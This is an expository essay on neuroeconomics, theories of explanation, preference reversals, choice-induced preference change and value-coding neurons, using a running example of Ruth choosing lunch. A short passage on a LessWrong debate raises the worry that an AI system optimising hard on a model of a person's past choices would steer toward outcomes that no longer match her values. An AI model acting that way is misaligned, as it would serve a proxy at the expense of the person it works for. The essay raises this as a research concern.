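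By the 2000s, economists could use scanners to study the brain, and some wanted to. In *Neuroeconomics* (2005), Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec proposed opening the "black box" of the brain, much as economists had already studied how firms work internally. They thought the main lesson for economics was that the brain consists of several interacting systems, in which deliberate processes sometimes interrupt automatic ones. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer objected that economic models make no assumptions about the physiology of the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them.

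Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position between these two. He thinks the two camps often use similar words for different things, and he puts their tasks into one set of symbols to prevent this. An economist wants to know f in

y = f(x, ω)

where y is what a person chooses, x is the list of things economists usually record, such as prices, taxes, age and income, and ω is everything else, including the state of the person's brain. A neuroscientist splits f into two steps. The situation produces brain activity, z = Z(x, ω), and that activity helps to produce the choice, y = Y(z, x, ω). Putting the steps together gives f(x, ω) = Y(Z(x, ω), x, ω).

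An economist who wants only f can ignore Z and Y. She needs to choose between two theories of the brain only if they imply different purchases at some price, and then she can hope to find out which is right by looking at purchases. Bernheim also doubts that explaining choices by processes in the brain would end the matter, because those processes have mechanisms of their own. He compares the mind to a Russian doll and asks whether good economics requires a mastery of string theory. But economists never have perfect data on f, and he thinks neuroscience may be of some help there.

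Whether f would explain Ruth's choices, as well as predict them, depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and each leads to a different conclusion about this small model.

### Deriving a choice from a law

Suppose soup is worth £6 to Ruth and curry £4.50. Her utility from a lunch is what it is worth to her minus its price, and she buys whichever lunch has the higher utility. Soup costs £4 and curry £3, so soup gives her a utility of 2 and curry 1.5, and she buys soup. An economist could measure how much each lunch is worth to her by varying the prices.

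Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from at least one law of nature and facts about the circumstances. In the utility model, we can deduce that Ruth buys soup from the generalisation "Ruth always buys the lunch with the higher utility", what each lunch is worth to her, and its price. This fits the pattern if the generalisation counts as a law, which is doubtful because it is about one woman and fails when she is distracted. On their account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ mainly in whether the event has already happened. If they were right, an as-if model that predicted well would explain just as well, provided its generalisations were true laws.

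Philosophers soon found deductions that explain nothing. A barometer falls before a storm, so we can deduce the storm from the reading, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, if the stallholder knows Ruth's habits and puts out a spoon whenever he can tell she will want soup, then "when there is a spoon, Ruth buys soup" predicts her order as reliably as the utility model does, even though hiding the spoon wouldn't change what she buys.

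Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example raises a different problem, which is that we can deduce a fact without explaining it. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is so tall. Similarly, if Ruth bought soup when curry cost £3, we can deduce from her utility model that soup cost at most £4.50, but her choice doesn't explain the stall's prices.

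Utility raises a further difficulty of its own. If the £6 only summarises how Ruth has chosen, then "she bought soup because its utility was higher" means almost the same as "she bought soup because she is someone who buys soup at these prices". That claim has some content, because it also applies to prices nobody has tried yet, but it doesn't identify what made her choose soup, because the utility it cites is only a summary of her choices.

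### What would happen at another price

James Woodward bases his account of explanation, set out in full in *Making Things Happen* (2003), on interventions. On his view, an explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different. It needs a relationship that continues to hold, at least within some range, when someone intervenes on one of its variables, but that relationship doesn't have to be a universal law.

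This rules out the spoon. It also rules out the backwards deduction, because the price of soup doesn't change if a friend orders soup for Ruth. Now suppose the stall raises the price of soup to £5 for reasons unrelated to her. The model puts her utility from soup at 1, below the 1.5 for curry, so it predicts that she will switch. If she does, and if other price changes also have the effects the model predicts, then the price of soup helps explain what she buys.

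On this account, "mindless" economics can be explanatory. Bernheim describes the economist's usual aim as finding a causal relationship, such as the effect of a tax on saving, and a model can get that relationship right without including anything about brains. So some as-if models are more than descriptive. Ruth's utility model can be causal about prices but only descriptive about the £6. To treat the £6 as a cause too, someone would have to find a way to change it and show that her purchases change as a result.

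Bernheim jokes about a graduate student who claims he can predict which shoppers will buy milk by watching whether they reach out and grab a carton. Unlike the barometer, reaching helps to cause what it predicts, since a shopper whose arm was held back wouldn't get the milk. But the economist wanted to know what makes people reach. Bernheim makes the same complaint about studies that predict purchases from brain activity during the decision. He accepts their scientific merit but thinks they do little to help someone who wants to know how prices and incomes affect purchases.

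He is more hopeful about lasting traits of the brain, even though knowing them might not explain any choice by itself. American workers with access to a 401(k), a pension plan run through the employer, may save more than others. The plan may cause this, or people who already like saving may seek out employers who offer one. If neuroscientists could identify a "patience marker", economists could compare equally patient workers with and without a plan. An "altruism marker" could similarly help economists study charitable giving, where friends influence one another and also choose friends who resemble them. An economist could then check whether Ruth gives more when her colleagues are naturally inclined to give, after accounting for her own natural inclination.

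Economists might also use brain responses to predict choices that nobody has observed. Bernheim reports an experiment in which people's neural responses to a small set of simple items predicted which ones they later chose, although they hadn't expected to choose. If that held more widely, a firm could estimate demand for a product before selling it. In each case the economist uses neural data only as a measurement, and can discard the neural details once she has her estimate.

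Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock added that one explanation is deeper than another if it continues to hold under a wider range of changes. Robert Lucas gave economists a reason to care about this in 1976, when he warned that patterns in past economic data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people adjust their expectations. He proposed modelling tastes, technology and expectations, which he hoped would stay stable or change in ways the model could predict. This requires more structure behind the behaviour, but that structure doesn't have to include neurons.

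### Matching the parts

Supporters of mechanistic explanation want to know how the price of soup affects Ruth's choice. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, also requires the description of a mechanism to run from its starting conditions to its end. For Ruth, this might begin with her eyes reading the menu. She then remembers earlier soups, some process rates the two lunches, another compares the ratings, and she says her order. Machamer, Darden and Craver add that a description "bottoms out" in whatever parts a given field treats as basic. This is a fair answer to the Russian doll problem, since neuroscientists don't have to explain their basic parts with string theory either.

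David Kaplan and Craver turned this into a test for models in 2011. They argued that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and that the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts. A model may simplify and leave things out, but predicting well isn't enough. In one of their examples, people wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. A well-known equation predicts the switch, but Kaplan and Craver regard it as a precise description rather than an explanation, because nothing in the equation stands for a part of the nervous system.

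For Kaplan and Craver, whether Ruth's utility model explains her choices depends on what happens inside her. Her brain may rate each lunch, take account of the price and pick the larger result. Or she may follow a rule of thumb, "soup, unless it costs more than £1.50 extra". As long as she is choosing between these two lunches, both versions of Ruth order the same thing at every pair of prices (ties aside). But nothing in the Ruth who follows the rule corresponds to the model's £6 or £4.50. Kaplan and Craver would say that the model explains the first Ruth's choices and only describes the second's.

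The two can still lead to different choices. Suppose a doctor tells Ruth that the soup is very salty, and she decides that it is now worth £2 less to her. If she compares worths, she switches to curry at the current prices. If she follows the rule, she keeps ordering soup until she revises the rule. We can therefore begin to work out which process she uses by observing what she orders, without scanning her brain.

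The economist Bernheim considers the hypothesis that people always choose whatever arouses the strongest activity in certain brain areas, for which neuroscientists had reported some support. He shows that textbook utility theory neither requires this hypothesis nor follows from it. If people work down a checklist of desirable properties, discarding options as they go, their choices will satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference even though nothing in their heads resembles a utility. But suppose Ruth's brain responds to soup with a strength of 5 and to curry with 4, and when the stall adds a pasty, her responses become 3 for soup, 4 for curry and 1 for the pasty. She follows the strongest response each time, so she takes soup from the short menu and curry from the long one, which violates the weak axiom.

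We could rule this out by also assuming that the order of Ruth's responses to any two lunches doesn't depend on what else is for sale. Bernheim questions the need to test this with a scanner, because if Ruth always chooses the lunch that evokes the strongest response, any change in the order that affects her choices will show up in those choices. A discovery about the brain's wiring would help if it guaranteed that the order stays stable for menus nobody has tried. At the time he thought the recordings were at least consistent with such wiring.

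Bernheim is more critical of people who infer an economic theory directly from a brain map. Samuel McClure and colleagues had reported in 2004 that some brain regions respond especially to rewards available immediately. Some readers took this as evidence for a popular model in which people give extra weight to the present and so abandon their own plans. Bernheim replies that where the brain processes rewards doesn't determine which pattern of choice results. A programmer can write software that evaluates immediate and delayed rewards in separate subroutines and never departs from its plans, or software that uses the same code for both and departs from its plans constantly.

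These points mostly support Gul and Pesendorfer, but their general claim is too strong. A choice axiom can hold only if people's brains can produce choices that obey it. If researchers could list every neural arrangement that produces such choices, and the evidence ruled them all out, they would have refuted the axiom without observing any choices. Bernheim thinks a complete list would probably be extremely hard to draw up. He suggests instead assuming a narrower theory of how the brain decides and testing the axiom under that assumption.

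Craver and Alexandrova (2008), in *No Revolution Necessary*, argue that neuroeconomics should be a mechanistic science. They reject both the revolutionary view that it will replace classical economics and the view that facts about psychology and the brain have no bearing on economics. They think neuroeconomics will prove useful if it changes how economists think about decisions, or how neuroscientists think about the brain mechanisms behind behaviour. For example, if most customers turned out to follow rules like Ruth's, an economist forecasting the effect of a warning about salt would need a different model. Economics can also guide neuroscience. Finance theorists had long treated an investment's expected return and its risk as separate quantities, and in 2006 Kerstin Preuschoff and colleagues looked for separate brain signals of the two during a gambling task, and found them.

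That standard is sensible but demanding. A brain scan that changes neither the economist's model nor the neuroscientist's would not meet it. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa expects any influence on economics to come through psychology, with neural data improving psychological theories and those theories improving economic models. He writes that whether this will happen is an empirical question on which "the jury is still out".

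### Explaining without the hardware

If psychology plays the mediating role, it may also be able to explain choice. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels for understanding an information-processing device, using a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is add, and why addition is the right operation. A customer's bill should not depend on the order of the goods, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding the last digits and carrying. The hardware level covers the physical parts, which may be cogs or transistors. Somebody could know every cog and still not see why the machine adds instead of multiplying. Marr compared trying to understand perception from neurons alone to trying to understand how birds fly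 by studying only feathers.

Ruth's utility model belongs at Marr's computational level. It specifies which lunch she picks at given prices and why that choice would be sensible for somebody with her tastes. Comparing worths and applying the £1.50 rule are two algorithms that could carry out this computation. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so people could usefully study one while knowing little about the others. This gives economists a legitimate reason to begin at the computational level, but their model may still be wrong, because Ruth's brain may not compute what they think it ought to.

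Daniel Weiskopf defended a stronger kind of independence in 2011. Psychologists often describe a mental process by what it does, such as retrieving a memory or comparing it with something in view. Weiskopf argued that models built from such descriptions can explain by meeting ordinary scientific standards, including correctly predicting the effects of interventions, even if their components don't correspond to the parts a neuroscientist would identify. Rating lunches might involve a dozen brain areas, each of which also does other jobs. No single part of the brain would then be the component that rates lunches, but distracting Ruth while she rates them could still change her order as the psychologist's model predicts.

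In 2014, Mazviita Chirimuuta used an example from neuroscience itself, divisive normalisation, in which neurons in many systems adjust their response to one input according to the other inputs. In a simple version, each response is the neuron's own input divided by the sum of all the inputs plus a constant. If the inputs are Ruth's utilities of 2 for soup and 1.5 for curry, and the constant is 0.5, the responses are 0.5 and 0.375. If the stall adds a pasty with a utility of 1, they fall to 0.4 and 0.3. The order stays the same but the gap narrows from 0.125 to 0.1, so if her neurons are as noisy as before, Ruth will choose curry over soup more often.

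Researchers have found this computation in animals as different as monkeys and fruit flies, and several different circuits seem able to carry it out. Chirimuuta therefore argued that its usefulness explains why it is so common, and that the details of any one circuit can't. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, and rescaling lets it signal differences among small inputs as well as among large ones. Her explanation refers to neurons but doesn't describe a biological mechanism.

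Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver had already replied to the general claim of autonomy in 2011. They hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the parts missing. If a psychologist divides Ruth's decision into remembering, rating and comparing, the analysis is true only if something in her does each of these. What neuroscientists know about the available parts then limits which analyses could be right, and a good analysis helps neuroscientists decide what to look for. On this view the two fields can't be fully independent. A sketch can still explain something before anyone has filled in the missing parts.

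Piccinini and Craver's reply works against Weiskopf, but it weakens their demand. They can treat a process spread over a dozen brain areas as a component of the mechanism, but then "component" no longer means a distinct piece of tissue, and they are requiring only that the model's processes really happen. Few psychologists would reject that requirement. The reply is less effective against Chirimuuta, who doesn't deny that some circuit performs each normalisation. She is asking why so many circuits perform the same computation, while a mechanist would explain how Ruth's brain rescales its responses.

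So an explanation of Ruth's choices doesn't have to describe neurons, but if it mentions a rating process, that process has to exist. Psychologists can test for it with salt warnings and distractions, but they have often wanted help from neuroscience too, because several models of a mental process usually fit the same answers and reaction times. Whether a neural explanation leaves the psychological process any causal role is a separate question.

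### Gears

Worley's term "gears" comes from a discussion on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, that ran largely apart from this philosophy. Valentine's *Gears in Understanding* (2017) proposed it for a property of models related to how tightly their parts constrain one another. Someone who understands a row of meshed gears can't imagine two neighbouring gears both turning clockwise. To test a model for this property, Valentine suggested asking how much else you would have to revise if the model proved false, whether it makes sense to imagine one variable being different while everything else stays the same, and whether you could work out a variable's value from the rest if you forgot it.

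Ruth's utility model does rather well on the last of these. Anyone who forgets that soup is worth £6 can recover the figure by adding the £1.50 difference at which she switches to the £4.50 for curry. But that is true whether or not her brain contains anything like a worth, because the calculation depends only on the model's algebra, which can be just as strict in an as-if model. Valentine's tests help catch an explanation that would fit whatever happened. Kaplan and Craver also require the parts of a model to correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and Valentine's tests don't check this.

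John Wentworth's 2019 posts come closer to the philosophers' views. He contrasts gears-level models with black-box models, which relate only inputs to outputs. Someone with a gears-level model can check it by looking inside the system, and can often tell which part of the system a new situation will disrupt. This combines Woodward's interest in changed conditions with the mechanists' interest in parts. Wentworth describes gears-level models as capital investments because they take more work at the start than fitting a curve to the data, but the work is worthwhile if the same understanding helps with many later problems. For someone with one problem and a deadline, fitting a curve may be the better choice, which is close to Friedman's view of the feather.

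The salt-sensitive rating and the £1.50 rule are both gears-level accounts of Ruth that leave out her neurons. Worley therefore made a further assumption when he looked for the gears in neurons.

### Is the generator harder to model than the behaviour?

Rohin Shah had objected to that bet on the grounds that people are much easier to model than the evolution that produced them. Worley granted that evolution is harder to model, but Shah seems to have misread this concession as disagreement. He called it an assertion rather than an argument, and asked whether Worley really believed that he could predict people better from evolutionary theory alone than by looking at people. Worley said no. He wanted researchers to keep looking at people, but thought they relied too much on evidence that is easy to collect today and didn't yet have models detailed enough to tell them what other evidence would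 matter.

Worley accepted the extra difficulty because of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises hard for it. A person's past choices are a measure of what she values. Worley feared that an AI system that optimised powerfully for a model of those choices would bring about situations where the model no longer matched her values. He hoped to avoid this by modelling the processes that produce the values. Shah thought Worley was assuming this failure would be severe instead of arguing for it. Worley responded by pointing to an argument he had made elsewhere.

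Evolution is a poor analogy for the generator Worley had in mind, because it worked over millions of years and nobody can rerun it with a change. The process that leads Ruth to her soup runs every lunchtime, and an experimenter can interfere with it. Bernheim's scepticism gives Shah better support. A complete neural model would derive each choice from an enormous amount of momentary detail, and an economist who wanted to know the effect of a price would have to treat nearly all of it as noise. Worley himself noted that researchers often explained things after the event when they would rather have predicted them.

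But Worley's worry about optimisation does identify the kind of case where a model of behaviour is weakest. The two versions of Ruth order the same lunches at every price but differ after the salt warning. A helper that only buys her lunch at the usual stall can ignore this difference, whereas one that invents new lunches to score well on its model of her would need to know which version of Ruth it was serving. Shah didn't propose relying on behaviour alone in such cases either. He said that for an AI system, he would want to know what its training rewards and, while it was still simple enough to understand, to ask it what it would do in other circumstances.

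## Do preferences produce decisions or summarise them?

In Worley's model, Ruth makes many decisions, and her preference for soup over curry is a pattern that somebody can find in them later. This reverses the usual explanation, in which Ruth orders soup for lunch because she already prefers it to curry.

In Worley's model, everything in the world affects everything near it, but some clusters of matter hold together well enough to be treated as agents with fuzzy boundaries. An agent acts when it causes events, and it decides when some process leads it to take one possible action instead of another. Worley defines values as the inputs to this process and preferences as regularities in the resulting actions. He treats preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, such as Ruth's wish that she liked curry more, in the same way.

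Worley was dissatisfied with the usual order partly because he found problems with both general and specific preferences. A general preference, such as liking cake better than cookies, can lead to cycles when combined with others. A preference for cake over cookies at one particular moment avoids cycles but gives little information about what the person would want in a new situation.

If preferences are only regularities, nobody can change what Ruth orders for lunch by changing her preference directly, just as nobody can make a batsman score runs by editing his average. They would have to change an input to her decision, such as how hungry she is. But Worley's definition of values as inputs is too broad without some restriction, because the menu board also helps determine what Ruth orders and nobody would call it one of her values. His best guess was that the relevant input is valence, roughly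 how good or bad something registers as being.

He also allowed an exception for self-aware agents such as people, who can observe their own preferences and be influenced by what they observe when they next decide. Suppose Ruth notices that she nearly always has soup and starts to think of herself as a soup person. If this leads her to order soup on a day when she would otherwise have tried the curry, her past decisions have helped produce the new one.

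### Steiner's objection about levels

Charlie Steiner's complaint that Worley had changed levels of description also applies to the decision process. An observer finds a decision process in Ruth only by choosing to describe her as having one, so the process is a regularity in a physical system, just as her preferences are.

Steiner suggested a simple fix: put the decision process at one level of description and preferences at a higher one. But on this version, preferences come neither before nor after decisions. "Ruth prefers soup" describes many of her lunches in coarser terms, perhaps including some she hasn't eaten yet, rather than an event that followed her decision. Only the discovery of the pattern has to come afterwards. The fix also left the inputs to the decision process at the lower level, which is why Steiner thought "values" was the wrong word for them.

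Worley replied that Steiner was "probably correct" about before and after, and that he himself had perhaps claimed too much in trying to show what was wrong with preference models. He also agreed that his account was a first pass with a lot of hand-waving. He conceded less about the word "values", saying that he had tried technical terms before and they had confused people just as much in a different way. This doesn't really answer Steiner's complaint that the inputs are different from what Worley had defined. Worley argued more convincingly that people often name something they see at a high level and then look for the lower-level mechanisms that make it up. That would justify using the same word if the inputs turned out to match what people call values, which nobody had shown.

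Steiner also suggested that a low-level description of a self-aware agent has to include a computation of the higher-level model. Ruth's brain, for example, contains a rough model of Ruth in which she likes soup. This makes Worley's exception more precise. Ruth's belief about the pattern in her lunches can influence her next order, even if the belief is false, but the pattern itself doesn't.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

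The usual picture, in which a stored ordering produces people's decisions, can be tested. If it is right, people should reveal the same ordering whether they choose between two options or put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to make people's choices and prices conflict. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

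Students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced them. In two of the three experiments they named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play, and in the other the most they would pay for it. The percentages below are calculated from the published frequencies.

| Experiment | Type of price | Of the times students chose the safe bet, how often they priced the long shot higher | Of the times they chose the long shot, how often they priced the safe bet higher |
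|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary stakes | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary stakes | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real payouts | Selling | 56% | 11% |

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In the first experiment, students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and those who later contradicted themselves gave ratings just as high as those who didn't.

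Random error doesn't explain them either. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, whether asked to choose or to price, and sometimes answers wrongly, with a different error rate for each task. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated the p needed to produce the frequencies they observed. The three experiments required p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but no value of p can do this, because the product is at most 0.25, when p is one half.

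Their explanation was that people use the information about a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing between bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but they don't adjust far enough. This hardly affects the price of a bet that is 99% certain, but it inflates the price of a long shot. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safe bets. When choosing, people can compare the two bets feature by feature, so they don't start from the amount they could win.

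The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets with varied prizes and losses, supports this account. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more often people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The more the long shot could win compared with the safe bet, the more often people priced the long shot higher (0.55), but this ratio of winnings had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03).

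The students in the third experiment played for money, saw every bet three times and heard a long explanation of why honest pricing was in their interest. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with one student whose choices contradicted his prices. All three times, he chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600, yet he priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 500, then 650, then 550. Someone holding both bets could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points. The experimenters interviewed eleven such students and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six did so fairly quickly, and three only after hearing how someone could take their points in this way. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they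 really felt.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found the same reversals among gamblers playing with real money, so the mistakes weren't limited to novices.

The reversals show that at least one of the two answers doesn't come straight from a stored ordering. Someone who believes in stored orderings could still say that choices reveal the ordering and prices distort it. But deciding that the price is the mistake requires an assumption about which of a person's answers are errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this assumption can't be derived from behaviour alone. The students' own accounts don't support one answer over the other. One told the interviewer that he had used "two different perspectives on the problem".

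### Liking what one has chosen

A second line of research suggests that choosing can itself alter a preference. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's rating to fall, an effect psychologists call spreading. They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has just turned down an art print they liked can reduce the discomfort by deciding they never liked it much.

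In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this design would find spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Their simplest example involves three fruits that a person has rated equally but doesn't like exactly equally. She picks the apple over the banana. Of the six possible orders of preference, three put the apple above the banana:

- apple, banana, cherry
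- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry ranks above the banana in two of these three orderings. If she now chooses between the two, we should expect her to pick the banana only about a third of the time, even if rejecting it didn't make her like it less. In an earlier experiment, 37% of four-year-olds' choices were for the item they had previously rejected. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that the children's preferences had changed.

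The same thing happens with rankings. Suppose people rank fifteen art prints, choose between the ones they put seventh and ninth, and then rank all fifteen again. In this invented example, 70% choose the seventh print, and their second rankings put it three places ahead of the ninth on average. If nobody's tastes have changed and the average gap for the whole group is still two places, the other 30% must now put the ninth print a third of a place ahead on average. The chosen print has gained one place on its rival in the first group and two and a third in the second. The average spread is 1.4 places, but only because the choices revealed preferences that the first, noisy ranking had missed.

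Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rank the prints twice before choosing. Their choice couldn't have affected the second ranking, but the print they later chose had already gained an average of 1.75 places on its rival. Among people who chose between the two rankings, as in Brehm's design, the chosen print gained 2.20 places, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second study, everyone expected to receive the print they chose, which made the choice matter more. The chosen print gained 1.94 places among people who chose between the rankings and 0.94 among those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06).

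Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem Chen and Risen had published alongside these studies is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a narrower case. The old design is still flawed, because people who hadn't chosen yet also showed spreading. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also produced spreading in a simulation in which every preference stayed fixed. The spread was clear after hard choices and almost absent after easy ones, a difference researchers had treated as a sign of dissonance.

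Later designs tried to remove the artefact, one of them by making choices that couldn't reveal an existing preference. Sharot (2010) told people that two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed only nonsense strings of letters. People still rated the destination they thought they had chosen more highly than before. When a computer made the choice, their ratings didn't change.

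Izuma and Murayama combined four results from studies that had dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional design. They concluded that the effect is real but that past studies had substantially overestimated it. A later meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, included only designs without the artefact and also found that choosing changes preferences.

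Not every experiment finds the effect. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no sign of it in an experiment where participants had to compare the items directly. Brus describes a 2018 experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic that met economists' usual standards and found no consistent change, but attributes this result to two shortcomings in its method. Brus's own experiment used price promotions to steer people's choices, and participants came to like the promoted products more. Together, these studies make a small effect likely, at least in some settings.

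Researchers also disagree about why spreading happens. Lee and Holyoak (2023) link it to people refining their estimates of the options while they decide. On that account, Ruth gets a better idea of how much she likes each lunch by thinking about them before she orders, rather than talking herself into the soup afterwards. This could explain some of the change in ordinary choices, but not the result with the nonsense letters, where people had nothing to compare.

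That result fits Steiner's version of Worley's exception better. The participants hadn't expressed any preference between the destinations, so there was no pattern in their actions to observe. They only believed that they had chosen. In a similar experiment by Johansson (2013), people who wrongly believed that they had chosen a face later rated it higher. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people may learn their own preferences much as they learn other people's, by watching what they do and making sense of it. If so, Ruth partly inferred that she is a soup person from her past lunches, and that belief in turn influences what she chooses later.

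### What construction rules out

These experiments count against the idea that people carry a fixed ordering of everything and read it off when asked. But they used options whose ordering would be easy to disturb. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the expected values of their bets, and Chen and Risen used prints from the middle of each person's ranking. Nobody in these studies came to prefer losing money to winning it. Even with the prints, when people ranked them twice before making any choices, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86.

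Chen and Risen also found that the first ranking helped to predict people's later choices, even after controlling for the second ranking. We would expect this if both rankings were imperfect measurements of something stable, although the test depended heavily on four people whose choice contradicted their second ranking. Chen and Risen call this stable thing a preference, and in their model it guides both rankings and choices, which is the role Worley gives to values. Much of the dispute about whether preferences come before or after decisions disappears once we say whether "preference" means the pattern in a person's choices or whatever produces that pattern.

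Stable causes can produce contradictory orderings. Suppose Ruth always chooses the bet with the better odds. When she prices a bet, she always starts from the prize and takes off 2% if winning is nearly certain or 60% if it isn't. Given the pair described earlier, she chooses the 99% chance of $4 over the one-in-three chance of $16, but prices the first at $3.92 and the second at $6.40. Somebody who knew her two rules could have predicted this reversal. A model that contained only one ordering of the bets must get either her choice or her prices wrong.

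This gives Worley some support for looking at what produces preferences instead of cataloguing them, but less for his guess about what he would find. If a single rating of each bet drove both choices and prices, the choices and prices should agree unless the task changed the rating. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv go further and use constructed preferences to argue that the brain may not compute values at all. The experiments with bets don't establish that, because a brain that computed a new value for each task could give the same contradictory answers.

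## Do neurons encode value, and does altering them alter choice?

If a brain computes how much each option is worth, some of its neurons should fire more when an option is worth more to the animal. To look for such neurons, experimenters need a measure of worth that doesn't come from the neurons. They can get one by offering a monkey two juices in varying amounts and finding out how much of one it will accept in place of the other.

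Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, used this method while recording from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region at the front of the brain, just above the eye sockets. They found neurons that encoded the value of different juices on a single scale, as the Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) explained to a general audience. This fits the common currency hypothesis that the brain compares different goods by first putting them on one scale.

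### Finding the exchange rate

The monkey chooses between two juices, A and B, and prefers A when the amounts are equal. In a typical trial, it sees coloured squares on a screen. The colour indicates the juice and the number of squares indicates the amount. The monkey then chooses by looking at one of two targets.

In an invented session, the monkey nearly always takes one drop of A over two drops of B, takes either equally often when B rises to three drops, and nearly always takes B when it rises to six. One drop of A is therefore worth three drops of B to this monkey. Experimenters call this ratio the relative value, ρ, and estimate it by fitting a curve to all the choices:

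P(choose B) = Φ(η × ln[(q_B / q_A) / ρ])

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps any number to a probability and zero to 50%. The steepness η measures how consistently the monkey chooses. The next table uses ρ = 3 and η = 4 for the normal session, then changes one at a time.

| Offer | Normal session: chance of taking B | A becomes worth 4 drops of B | Steepness falls by half |
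|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 5% | under 1% | 21% |
| 1 drop of A or 3 of B | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | 88% | 50% | 72% |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | nearly 100% | 95% | 92% |

When A becomes more valuable, the monkey chooses it more often at every offer. When the steepness falls, the monkey is still indifferent at three drops, but it more often chooses against its usual preference. By varying the amounts, an experimenter can estimate how much the monkey likes A separately from how consistently it chooses. Ruth's hundred lunches didn't allow this, because the stall offered her the same soup and curry every day.

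### Three groups of cells

Once experimenters know the exchange rate, they can express every offer in the same unit. Let a drop of B be worth 1, so that a drop of A is worth 3, and suppose the monkey takes six drops of B over one drop of A. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of OFC neurons, each of which would track a different part of this event:

- Offer value cells track the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. A cell for A would signal 3 and a cell for B would signal 6.
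- Chosen value cells track the value of whatever the monkey takes, which is 6. They would respond equally strongly if it had taken two drops of A.
- Chosen juice cells signal which juice the monkey takes, regardless of the amount.

The chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common scale, because a neuron that responded only to flavour or volume wouldn't respond the same way to two drops of A and six drops of B. A single offer value cell is harder to interpret, since the value of A rises with the number of drops. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, warn that a neuron that follows one feature of a reward may not represent value in any general sense, and they consider even two features a fairly weak test. They also point out that many OFC neurons respond to the sensory features of the goods. *Absence of Spatial Tuning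 in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports that 65% of the neurons recorded at the same site in one monkey, and 54% in another, distinguished between types of juice.

Bernheim thought neuroscience could help economists if it showed that the brain's responses rank options in the same order whatever else is on the menu. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reported that some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative is. *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (Harvard Gazette, 2007) gives the example of a restaurant, where such a cell would respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster.

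The cells do adjust to the range of values on offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, an offer value cell's firing rate rises in a straight line with value, but less steeply when the range is wider. The same drop of juice therefore adds fewer spikes (nerve impulses) in a session with a wider range. The monkeys' preferences didn't change with the range, so some later step in the decision must correct for the adjustment.

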